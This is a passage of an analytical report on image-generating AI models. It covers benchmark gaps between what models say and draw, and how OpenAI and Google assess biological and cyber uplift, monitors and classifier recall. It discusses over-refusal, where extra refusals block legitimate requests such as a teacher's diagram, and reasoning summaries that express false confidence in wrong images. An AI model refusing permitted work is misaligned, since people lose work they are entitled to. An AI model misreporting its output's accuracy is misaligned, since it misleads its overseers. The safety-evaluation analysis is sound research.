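| Numbers of objects | 25 / 10 / 7 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| Editing instructions | 96 / 90 / 86 | 73 / 78 / 65 |
| Reasoning | 73 / 56 / 51 | 61 / 31 / 13 |

The GPT results come from two models, GPT-5-mini for text and GPT-Image-1 for pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the original Nano Banana, produced both kinds of answer itself and had the larger gap between them on reasoning. On editing instructions, however, it carried out the edits slightly more often than it described the result correctly.

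Later models still produce convincing pictures of wrong answers. *RS-Gen* (2026) reports that GPT-Image-2 scored 94.9 for visual plausibility on edits that require reasoning about time, cause, space or logic, but got only 49.4% of them right. Nano Banana Pro's results were similar, at 94.4 and 48.3%.

*GIR-Bench* (2025) traces some failures to the step from reasoning to drawing. Models could draw the Charging Bull, a well-known American statue, when the prompt named it. When a prompt described a subject only indirectly, they could identify it correctly and still draw the wrong thing. The paper suggests that many designs connect a capable language model to its image component through a link that carries too little information. It also notes that training data mostly pair a finished description with a finished image, without showing how one leads to the other.

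A model can also be better at drawing something than at describing it. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports that one model could reproduce famous film posters from memory but made more than seven times as many factual errors when it described them in words.

Wang and colleagues tested whether teaching a model a fact through text also changes the pictures it makes, and vice versa. They trained open models on about 100 facts, some of them deliberately false, such as treating a microwave oven as a rice cooker. When they taught a false fact through text answers, the text changed but the pictures barely did, and the reverse happened when they trained on pictures. Genuinely new facts carried over a little better. If commercial models behave the same way, a developer who corrects a mistake in a model's written instructions can't assume that the pictures will also improve.

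### Does reasoning before drawing help?

On UEval, the reasoning model GPT-5-Thinking scored slightly higher overall than GPT-5-Instant, at 66.4 against 65.2. Its advantage came entirely from its text, which scored 83.8 against 77.7. Its pictures scored lower, at 49.1 against 52.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest picture score, 56.4. These models may differ in more than their reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

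*Thinking in Pictures* (2026) provides a better test, in which the same model draws with and without written reasoning. On 200 tasks, reasoning raised Gemini 3.1 Flash Image's score from 59.1 to 66.5 out of 100, and BAGEL's from 33.6 to 39.7. Reasoning made no significant difference to a system based on Qwen-Image-Edit.

A capable language model can also do the reasoning for an image model. In *GenOlympiad* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5, which raised the image model's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0. Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 with the original prompts. PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model designed for rewriting prompts, made almost no difference, so the quality of the reasoning matters.

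The gains were large for text in the image and for prompts that required a hidden calculation, but very small for spatial and three-dimensional reasoning. This makes sense if the rewritten prompt supplies the answer in words. "Write 42 on the sign" gives the image model the result of the calculation, but with "pass the lace under the loop" it still has to work out what that looks like.

*Unified Thinker* (2026) reports that adding a separate reasoning module improved pictures that required reasoning but slightly reduced the quality of simple edits. This matters for goal images made from a user's photo, which need both reasoning and careful editing. ChatGPT's thinking mode plans before it draws, but OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0 compares the modes only on safety, so it doesn't show how much the planning improves accuracy.

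Models can also reason after drawing, by inspecting the picture and trying again. In *Thinking in Pictures*, one round raised Gemini's score by 7.0 points and two rounds raised it by 9.4. For BAGEL, one round added 3.7 points, but two rounds put its score 3.2 points below where it was with no checking. A weak model may misjudge a good picture or damage it while trying to fix it.

Even a strong model's approval is not reliable evidence that a picture is right. *Banana100* (2026) examined the reasoning summaries that Nano Banana Pro returns with each image. The summaries occasionally noted a mismatch, which led to another attempt, but most expressed full confidence, even when the picture completely failed to match the prompt. Training may help. *UniRL-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to judge whether a picture matched its prompt, which improved both its judgements and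 its corrections.

### Does learning to draw improve understanding?

*UniG2U-Bench* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether learning to draw helps a model answer questions about images. It compared models that can draw with related models that can't, using 3,000 questions. Of the 17 models that can draw but answered without doing so, 13 scored below their counterparts. MammothModa2 scored 7.8 points lower than Qwen3-VL-8B, the model it was built on. Several models did improve on spatial questions and visual illusions.

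Not every model had a closely matched counterpart. BAGEL scored 2.5 points above the nearest available match, but other differences in training could explain the gain.

Controlled training experiments avoid this problem. Wu, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models*, a different group from the one behind the headset experiment, trained small models on understanding, on drawing, or on both. The effect depended on the design:

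- When one network handled everything, joint training raised the score on visual and spatial questions from 60.7 to 61.8, but an automatic rating of the pictures fell from 7.05 to 5.92.
- When images had a separate branch of their own, the score for following drawing prompts rose from 57.6 to 63.5, but the score on visual and spatial questions fell from 59.5 to 57.5.
- When only the images being generated had a separate branch, the model scored well on both, with 62.4 for questions and 64.0 for drawing.

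The last design also had extra training in reconstructing images, and the researchers did not report versions trained on each task alone. Its results show that the two abilities can coexist, but not how much each helped the other. In further experiments, the benefits were clearest when both tasks used the same knowledge. For example, training the model to draw geometric diagrams improved its answers to geometry problems.

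Training a model to understand images seems to improve its image generation more reliably than the reverse. In *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), researchers at Meta and Oxford kept the amount of one type of training data fixed while adding more of another. Adding image-understanding data clearly improved the generated images, while adding image-generation data had a roughly neutral effect on understanding and language. *UMM-JEPA* (2026) reports the same pattern in its review of other controlled studies.

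One model may still be better than two at adapting a photo. Wu, Diao and their colleagues compared a single model with a pipeline in which one model wrote an editing instruction and another carried it out. With the same base model and training data, the single model was better at edits that required reasoning about the original image. A written instruction such as "move the lever to the other side" may leave out details that a single model can take from the photo.

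### Drawing to solve a problem

People often sketch a problem before answering it. In *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026) used six kinds of visual puzzle to test whether models benefit from doing the same. In one condition, the model redrew the puzzle with a grid and coordinates before answering. In another, it drew the result of every move. The table gives Nano Banana 2's percentage accuracy on the easy puzzles. There seem to have been only 20 easy puzzles of each kind, so each puzzle is worth five percentage points.

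| Puzzle | Words only | One drawn grid | A picture for every move | Correct grid supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a way through a maze | 35 | 55 | 10 | 85 |
| Pushing boxes to their targets | 20 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| Reading letters along a path | 25 | 50 | 30 | 90 |
| Matching pairs | 35 | 70 | 15 | 100 |
| Freeing a parked vehicle | 10 | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Sliding blocks | 10 | 30 | 5 | 60 |

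Drawing a single grid helped with every puzzle, but drawing each move rarely did, probably because errors accumulated. Zhu and colleagues argue that the main weakness is reading pictures, since even correct grids rarely helped the open models. But correct grids helped Nano Banana 2 much more than the grids it drew itself, so poor drawing also limited its performance.

A wrong picture could reduce a model's accuracy more than random noise did. Qwen3.6-Plus solved 70% of easy mazes with words alone and 83% with a grid drawn by Nano Banana 2. It solved 60% when random noise replaced the grid and only 15% when the picture showed a different maze.

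Wen and colleagues found that drawing each move sometimes helped. BAGEL's accuracy on mazes rose from 2% to 28%, but Ovis-U1's on sliding puzzles fell from 33% to below 1%. Zhu and colleagues found that this type of test can reveal to the model how many moves the shortest solution needs. When they removed that hint, Show-o2's score on one puzzle fell from 57% to zero, so the pictures may have contributed little to some of the earlier gains.

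Results on more varied questions are mostly negative. *Can image generation help visual reasoning?* (2026) gave a vision-language model helper images from a separate generator. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 3.9 points on three tests, and editing the images up to ten times did not restore the lost accuracy.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from giving models correct pictures. *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning* (2025) reports an average relative gain of 33.7% when models received intermediate pictures that people had prepared. But *ThinkMorph-SSL* (2026) found no benefit even from a correct picture, and concludes that a model needs training to use one. *ThinkMorph* (2025) reports gains after training on reasoning that mixes text and images.

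The benefit of such training may not depend on producing images later. *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space* (2026) trained one model to reason with intermediate images, then used it to train another to reason in text alone. The paper reports that intermediate images increasingly interfered with long chains of reasoning.

### What a text-only test can predict

A text-only test can show whether a model knows a procedure. *StepBench* (2026), for example, tests whether models can fill in a missing step, find a step that belongs to another procedure and put shuffled steps in order. Failing such a test is a bad sign for illustrated instructions, because a model that plans in words will carry any mistakes in its plan into the images. But these tests don't measure whether the model can draw the steps correctly, such as showing a valve pointing the right way.

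GapEval's scores roughly indicate how well a correct text answer predicts a correct picture. On reasoning questions, GPT-Image-1's picture was right about 70% of the time when GPT-5-mini's text was right, and 19% of the time when it was wrong. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the figures were 21% and 46%, so a correct picture was less likely when the text answer was correct. That result is strange and may partly reflect how the researchers grouped the questions, but it is still a reason not to assume that one model's pattern holds for another.

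How much a text test can predict also depends on what the picture adds:

| What the picture adds | What a text test can show | What only the picture can show |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer presentation | Whether the facts are right | Whether the drawing preserves them |
| New information | Little, because the text may not mention it | Whether the extra details are real or invented |
| Adaptation to a photo | Whether the model recognises the objects, if the test includes the photo | Whether it changes the right object and leaves the rest alone |

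Where accuracy matters, someone therefore has to examine the pictures directly, as OpenAI had an expert do for hazardous content in Images 2.0. A paired test would show where a model goes wrong. For each step of the tube change, researchers could ask the model which way the valve points, have it draw the step, and then ask it which way the valve points in its own picture. If the first answer is right but the picture is wrong, the second answer shows whether the model can see its mistake. One more request would test whether it can correct the picture.

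## How has image output changed the assessment of dangerous capabilities?

When OpenAI added native image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it ran no additional tests under its policy for severe risks. By April 2026 it was screening every image going into or out of its new image model for biological hazards, because an expert had found that a few generated images were accurate enough to possibly help a novice. OpenAI tested the next version differently and kept the precautions even though the result was reassuring. Neither method shows whether a novice with harmful aims would achieve more with images than with text alone.

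### From GPT-4o to Images 2.6

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three categories: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card (August 2026) describes the "High" threshold in biology as the ability to give novices meaningful assistance in creating known severe threats. OpenAI applies stronger safeguards to models it treats as High. The underlying idea is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with a model than with their other resources.

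The March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o already treated instructional images as a risk. OpenAI listed the ability to draw text and instructional diagrams among the features that set the model apart from earlier ones, and warned that without safety controls it could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". OpenAI added in a footnote, without giving a reason, that the launch did not trigger any Preparedness evaluations beyond those it had already done for GPT-4o. It may have assumed that drawing gave the model no dangerous knowledge that it could not already put into words.

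OpenAI treated weapon diagrams as prohibited content, alongside violent and sexual images. Some of these diagrams would still need ordinary content rules even if pictures did add uplift, because a drawing of a conventional weapon can be dangerous without falling into any of the three tracked categories.

OpenAI changed its approach to biology with ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026. It wrote prompts for infographics and other images that could help a novice make dangerous substances, including biotoxins, and asked a bioweapons expert to examine the results. The expert found that, in "limited cases", the images were accurate enough to potentially give a novice uplift on harmful tasks. OpenAI therefore set its safeguards as if the model had High capability in biology.

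OpenAI treated Images 2.0 as if it had crossed the threshold, but did not conclude that it had. It had made a similar decision about an earlier product that could carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* reports that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High anyway. For Images 2.0, OpenAI did have specific pictures that worried an expert.

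In September 2026, OpenAI assessed the two models behind ChatGPT Images 2.5 (GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst and GPT-Image-2.5-Flare) by having them answer existing test questions inside an image. OpenAI reports that neither model crossed the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity, but it kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

The cybersecurity test was new for Images 2.5. OpenAI had excluded that category for Images 2.0, arguing that image models can't create and execute code in a way that would let someone scale up attacks. For Images 2.5, it applied this argument only to AI self-improvement. OpenAI doesn't explain the change, but testing seems more cautious than ruling out the risk in advance, because a model can write code or technical advice inside a picture even if it can't run the code.

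Images 2.6 followed on November 4. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* website, where it publishes its safety tests, lists a separate system card for Images 2.6 that covers capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. By then, according to OpenAI, people were creating 4 billion images a week with its products. At that scale, even very rare failures could produce many harmful images.

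### Looking at the picture or grading the answer

Expert review has the advantage of examining the material a user would receive. An expert can spot an arrow pointing the wrong way or a label on the wrong part, and judge whether a missing detail would stop a beginner. An automatic comparison with a reference picture would probably miss much of this.

But OpenAI doesn't say how many pictures the expert saw, what share were accurate enough to cause concern, or how the expert decided. With only one reviewer, agreement can't be measured either. The radiologists in the study of synthetic scans described earlier often disagreed about whether a picture was usable, and a second bioweapons expert might have had a higher or lower standard.

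A small review is much better at raising an alarm than at ruling out a danger. A few accurate pictures are enough to show that a model can produce them. If the expert had found none, this would have meant little unless the sample was large. As a rough rule, when none of n independent samples shows a problem, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

If all of 30 pictures were harmless, for example, the true rate of dangerous ones could still be about 10%.

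The test for Images 2.5 avoided the need for an expert to judge each picture:

1. OpenAI took questions from tests that it already used for language models.
2. It instructed the image model to generate a picture containing a visible scratchpad, where it could work through the problem, and a final answer.
3. It graded only the final answer in the picture, using the test's existing criteria.

Testing an image model on the same questions as text models lets evaluators compare them and gives a definite score. But OpenAI doesn't name the tests or publish the scores, so readers can't tell whether the two models fell just below the threshold or far short of it.

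The main weakness is that a written answer inside an image doesn't show whether the model can draw. A model could correctly answer a question about how to hold a tool and still draw the wrong grip, and the grader would never see the drawing. Earlier tests found large gaps between what models could state and what they could draw, so a test of one ability can't replace a test of the other.

The method could also understate what a model can draw. Some image models struggle to work out facts but draw them well once the prompt supplies them. In ChatGPT, a much stronger language model can write that prompt, and this kind of rewriting greatly improved GPT-Image-2.5's score in the *GenOlympiad* test. OpenAI doesn't say whether a language model helped the image models in its biology and cybersecurity tests. If they worked alone, their scores would not reflect what the complete product could produce.

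The format may also have lowered the models' scores. The scratchpad has to fit on the canvas, whereas a text model can reason at much greater length, and a correct answer might be marked wrong if a word or number is garbled.

| | Expert review (Images 2.0) | Answers inside an image (Images 2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewer or grader judged | The whole picture | The final written answer |
| Would a wrong drawing beside a correct answer count against the model? | Yes, if the expert noticed it | No |
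| Can OpenAI compare the result with text models? | Only loosely | Yes, on the same questions |
| What did OpenAI publish? | One expert's finding of "limited cases" | Whether the models crossed the thresholds |
| Does it show what a novice can do with the picture? | No | No |

The two results are compatible, because Images 2.5 could fall below the threshold on the questions and still draw diagrams as accurate as the ones that concerned the expert. Its diagrams may well be more accurate, since OpenAI says it improved the accuracy of infographics. But the system card for Images 2.5 reports no new expert review, so OpenAI was right not to relax its safeguards on the basis of the question test.

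A stronger assessment would use both methods and also compare instructions for the same task with and without the generated pictures. Several experts could rate each version, not knowing which model had produced it. If the pictures only repeated the text, the experts should see no difference in how much a novice could learn. Including pictures from an older model would show whether the danger was increasing from one version of the model to the next.

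### The case for added uplift

In assessing biological risk, OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning practical laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. This is a reason to worry about pictures, because they can show some tacit knowledge, including how to hold an instrument, how two parts fit together and what a material should look like when a step has worked.

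The headset experiment by Wu and colleagues offers some indirect support, since generated guidance helped most with the steps of household tasks that depended on people's own materials. A laboratory novice might similarly benefit from seeing the expected result on their own bench. A picture can also overcome a language barrier or replace a paragraph the person would have misread.

Small improvements could matter a great deal in a long procedure, because one failed step may spoil the rest. Suppose that a harmless procedure has ten steps. A beginner with written instructions has a 95% chance of getting each of eight easy steps right and a 50% chance on each of two difficult ones. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole procedure is

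0.95⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 17%

If pictures raised the chance of success on the two difficult steps to 70%, it would become

0.95⁸ × 0.7² ≈ 33%

These numbers are invented, but they show how pictures could nearly double a beginner's chance of success while helping with only two of ten steps.

### The case that text already gives most of the help

The example depends on the pictures being right, and the difficult steps are where they seem most likely to be wrong. The models that Wu and colleagues tested had trouble with grips, soft materials and contact between tools and objects, and the video models in *LabInstruct* were weak at showing longer sequences of laboratory actions. If a picture in the invented example helped with one difficult step but misled the beginner on the other, lowering the chance of success there to 30%, the overall chance would be

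0.95⁸ × 0.7 × 0.3 ≈ 14%

This is slightly worse than with text alone, so flawed pictures could hinder a novice. That is not a reliable safeguard, however, because models are improving and a person can ask for several versions.

Another objection is that even an accurate image model may add little, because language models can already explain much of what a user would need. OpenAI uses four tests of practical laboratory knowledge to decide whether a model has High capability in biology, including one with 350 virology troubleshooting questions, some with images. The August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna exceeded OpenAI's indicative thresholds on three of the four tests, and the company treats both models as High.

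Troubleshooting may depend more on image input than on image output. Someone whose experiment has failed can show a model a photo and ask what went wrong. The useful part of the answer may be the diagnosis, such as "the mixture is too thin", and a picture of a thicker mixture would add little. Ordinary laboratory skills also appear in published photographs and videos, which, unlike generated images, show a real person doing the task correctly.

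The disagreement therefore comes down to a difference between two probabilities:

added uplift of pictures = P(success with text and pictures) − P(success with text)

OpenAI's expert judged whether some pictures could help a novice, but not how much they would add to written instructions. A picture might help someone who had no other instructions but be useless to someone who already had a good written explanation. To estimate how much pictures add, researchers would have to know which steps novices fail at when they have text, and whether generated pictures of those steps are accurate enough to help.

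The case for added uplift seems strongest when the pictures are specific to the user. Generic pictures of standard equipment are already easy to find, but no existing picture shows the next step on a particular person's bench. The household experiment doesn't show that this advantage extends to laboratory work, which is less forgiving and requires more practice. But it does mean developers should not dismiss the risk just because the same facts are available in text.

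### An experiment with harmless procedures

The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 report no trial in which novices worked with and without generated pictures. Researchers could run one without using dangerous material. They could choose harmless procedures that require careful measuring, handling and record-keeping, such as diluting food dye to a set of target concentrations or growing baker's yeast. Participants with no laboratory experience would work in one of four randomly assigned groups:

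| Group | What participants can use |
|---|---|
| Ordinary resources | The internet and textbooks |
| Text model | Ordinary resources and written answers from a general-purpose model |
| Text and generated pictures | The same model, with image output switched on |
| Text and real photographs | The same model, with photographs of an expert doing each step |

The difference between the two middle groups would measure the uplift that generated pictures add. The photographs would show how much pictures could help if image generators made no mistakes. If the photographs helped and the generated pictures didn't, accuracy would be the limiting factor, and a better model could quickly raise the risk. If neither helped, better image generation would make little difference to these tasks.

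Everyone with access to the model should be able to upload photos of their work. Otherwise, the group with generated pictures might do better only because the model could see their mistakes. Participants should also have enough time for several attempts, because a picture might help people learn a technique faster without improving their first attempt.

The results should be measurable without relying on participants' own ratings, since earlier studies found that people often fail to notice when instructions have made their work worse. For example, an instrument can measure the concentration of a dye, and graders who don't know which group a participant was in can score each step from video.

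The trial would need to be fairly large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ in the share of people who succeed, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / Δ²

participants, where p is the average success rate of the two groups. To distinguish a success rate of 30% from one of 50%, the researchers would need about 96 people per group. To distinguish 30% from 40%, they would need about 364. A small trial that found no significant effect would therefore be weak evidence that pictures are safe.

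Success with food dye shows that people have learned some general laboratory skills, but even after a large trial, specialists would have to judge how far those skills would take someone with harmful aims. The results would also apply only to the models tested, though researchers could repeat the procedures with each new generation of image models to see whether the gap between generated pictures and real photographs was closing.

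### Checks on prompts, photos and finished images

OpenAI can limit the risk before anyone runs such a trial. For Images 2.0, it checks each request at three points. Classifiers examine the prompt before it reaches the image model, a safety-focused reasoning model examines any text and photos that go into the generator, and the same reasoning model examines the finished picture before the user sees it. For Images 2.5, OpenAI added a combined analysis of the prompt and input photos to identify malicious edits.

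Because OpenAI treated the model as High in biology, it added a version of its biological safety policy written for images. Images need their own policy because a check designed for text can't be expected to recognise what a picture conveys through arrows, shapes and the position of objects. OpenAI also uses more capable models and human reviewers to look for patterns of misuse after the fact, and can suspend accounts. Looking for patterns is particularly important for procedures, since a single step may look harmless even when the overall purpose is harmful.

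Stricter checks can also block legitimate requests. In March 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-4o's safeguards on thousands of conversations with red teamers, people it had recruited to provoke prohibited output. With checks on prompts and outputs, the system avoided prohibited output 95.5% of the time and accepted allowed requests 94.1% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse, the system avoided prohibited output 97.1% of the time but accepted only 85.6% of allowed requests. On prompts that reflected ordinary use, the acceptance rate fell only from 99.6% to 99.3%.

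A teacher who wants a diagram of a school chemistry experiment would notice the difference between 94% and 86%. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report an equivalent measure of how often the newer safeguards wrongly block requests for useful instructions.

### Why a lower recall can be equally safe

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts designed to produce prohibited images of all kinds, including violent and sexual ones. A model judge graded each picture ten times, and the consensus determined whether it counted as violating. OpenAI reports that the prompt and image checks together had a recall, the share of violating pictures caught, of 96.1% in instant mode and 87.5% in thinking mode.

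Thinking mode scored considerably worse on this measure, but its share of safe outputs was almost the same (99.2%, compared with 99.1% in instant mode) because it produced far fewer violating images to begin with. The table converts OpenAI's results into rounded numbers per 1,000 generated images.

| Per 1,000 images from adversarial prompts | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images generated | 220 | 67 |
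| Caught by the checks | 211 | 58 |
| Missed by the checks | 9 | 8 |

The share of harmful pictures that reach users depends on both numbers:

harmful share = share of generated images that violate the rules × (1 − recall)

For instant mode, this is 22.0% × 3.9% ≈ 0.9%. For thinking mode, it is 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.8%.

OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones where possible. This explains why there were fewer violating images, and probably why recall was lower too. If the model makes the most obvious requests safe, the violating images that remain will tend to come from requests that are harder to detect. Consistent with this, the prompt check alone would have caught 77.2% of the violating images in instant mode, but only 47.8% in thinking mode.

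The gap in recall is unlikely to be due to chance. The two figures are based on 685 and 464 violating images, with rough margins of error of 1.5 and 3 percentage points. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger because OpenAI ran the same prompts more than once in thinking mode to collect enough violating images.

The two modes' similar shares of safe outputs also depend on the mix of prompts. Thinking mode relies more on the model's own judgement, while instant mode relies more on the checks that follow. If a new kind of harmful request got past the model's judgement, the weaker recall of those checks would matter more. The separate model used to judge the outputs could also have missed some harmful pictures, particularly those where the danger lay in a technical detail rather than an obviously violent or sexual scene. The 99% figures would then be too high for both modes.

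### The missing figure for biology

The published recall figures cover all prohibited images together. OpenAI built a separate set of 772 images in the biology risk category to test the safety monitor for Images 2.0. It reports that recall and precision (the share of flagged images that are truly harmful) were comparable to those of its similar systems for text, but gives neither number.

The set was large enough to produce a useful figure. If the monitor had caught 95% of 772 harmful images, the margin of error would have been about 1.5 percentage points. Measuring precision also requires harmless images, because a monitor can't raise a false alarm on a set that contains only harmful ones. OpenAI doesn't explain which harmless images it used, and this matters because a dangerous diagram is much easier to distinguish from a holiday photo than from a page of a biology textbook.

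For Images 2.5, OpenAI again reports comparable recall and precision for biological images, this time without giving the size of the test set.

Overall recall is a poor substitute for these figures because the consequences of a mistake differ greatly between categories. If, hypothetically, the biological policy should block one in every million of the 4 billion weekly images, the checks would need to catch 4,000 images a week. They would miss about 156 with a recall of 96.1%, and about 500 with a recall of 87.5%. Most of the missed images might be too inaccurate or incomplete to help anyone, but an accurate one could be copied and shared indefinitely, so recall for biological images should be reported separately.

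### What the wrongdoing results cover

OpenAI published results by category for Images 2.5. The category closest to instructions for crime is "nonviolent and violent wrongdoing", although OpenAI doesn't say how many of its prompts asked for instructions. The table shows the results for that category.

| Model | Harmful image shown | Blocked | Safe image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst (Images 2.5) | 2.86% | 10.2% | 86.9% |
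| Flare (Images 2.5) | 3.27% | 9.4% | 87.3% |
| Images 2.0 | 2.45% | 9.8% | 87.8% |

Both new models seem slightly worse than Images 2.0, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. The percentages are consistent with a set of 245 prompts, in which the new models would have shown seven and eight harmful images and Images 2.0 six. Differences of one or two images are too small to establish which model is safer.

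Wrongdoing had the highest share of harmful images shown for both new models, whose overall shares were only 1.09% and 1.41%. Of Sunburst's wrongdoing results that were either blocked or harmful, about 78% were blocked, compared with more than 99% for sexual images. This ratio isn't quite the same as recall, because some blocked requests might have produced safe images, but it suggests that the checks are worse at detecting wrongdoing than sexual content.

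That would be unsurprising for instructional images. Nudity is visible in the picture, but a diagram of a mechanism can look the same in an engineering course and in a plan for a crime. The monitor therefore has to assess what the diagram would allow someone to do and often why the user wants it.

These results shouldn't be compared directly with those OpenAI published in April. The checks for Images 2.0 missed about 0.9% of images in April, but as the baseline in September's test, Images 2.0 showed harmful images for 1.64% of prompts. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, grading or safeguards between tests, so the higher figure doesn't show that Images 2.0 became less safe. OpenAI also cautions that it designed its prompts to provoke violations and that they don't represent ordinary use.

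### Google's documents and outside evaluators

Google assesses severe risks under its Frontier Safety Framework. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the framework covers four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Like OpenAI's framework, Google's groups risks by type of harm, not by whether the model produces text or images.

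Google's image models often build on a general-purpose model with its own documentation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image*, for example, covers tests of image generation and editing, and refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite model card for the evaluation of the underlying model. This division is efficient if the image version only presents information the base model can already give in text. But tests of the base model's text can't establish whether a diagram is accurate enough to teach a practical skill, which OpenAI's expert had to judge.

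Google measures some abilities that matter for both useful and harmful instructions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card* rates the factual accuracy of the model's infographics at 1,074 when the model works on its own and 1,114 when it can think first and search for text and images. The original Nano Banana is rated 881. If thinking and search make ordinary infographics more accurate, a risk assessment should include them too, because a test of the image generator alone could miss part of what users can get from the product.

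Outside evaluators could make these assessments more convincing. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organisation, reports in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that a pre-launch version of the model scored higher than any model it had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. The model also did well on tasks such as reproducing published biological AI tools. These results concern knowledge and computer-based work, so they don't show how much a generated picture would help someone working in a laboratory.

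The same kind of access would be useful for image models. An outside group could choose its own prompts, have several experts review the pictures, and publish how many pictures they reviewed and how often they agreed. This would address the main weaknesses of OpenAI's expert review, and keeping the pictures confidential would avoid spreading dangerous diagrams.

OpenAI's checks work because every request passes through its systems, and its reviewers can suspend an account. The developer of an open-weight image model, which people can download and run on their own computers, has no comparable control after release. It has to rely much more on what it removes from the training data and what it finds in testing before release.

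The open models in the diagram tests described earlier were much less accurate than the best commercial ones. This gives some reassurance about models from early 2026, but if a later open model draws diagrams as accurate as those that concerned OpenAI's expert, its developer will not be able to add a reliable check to the copies people have already downloaded.
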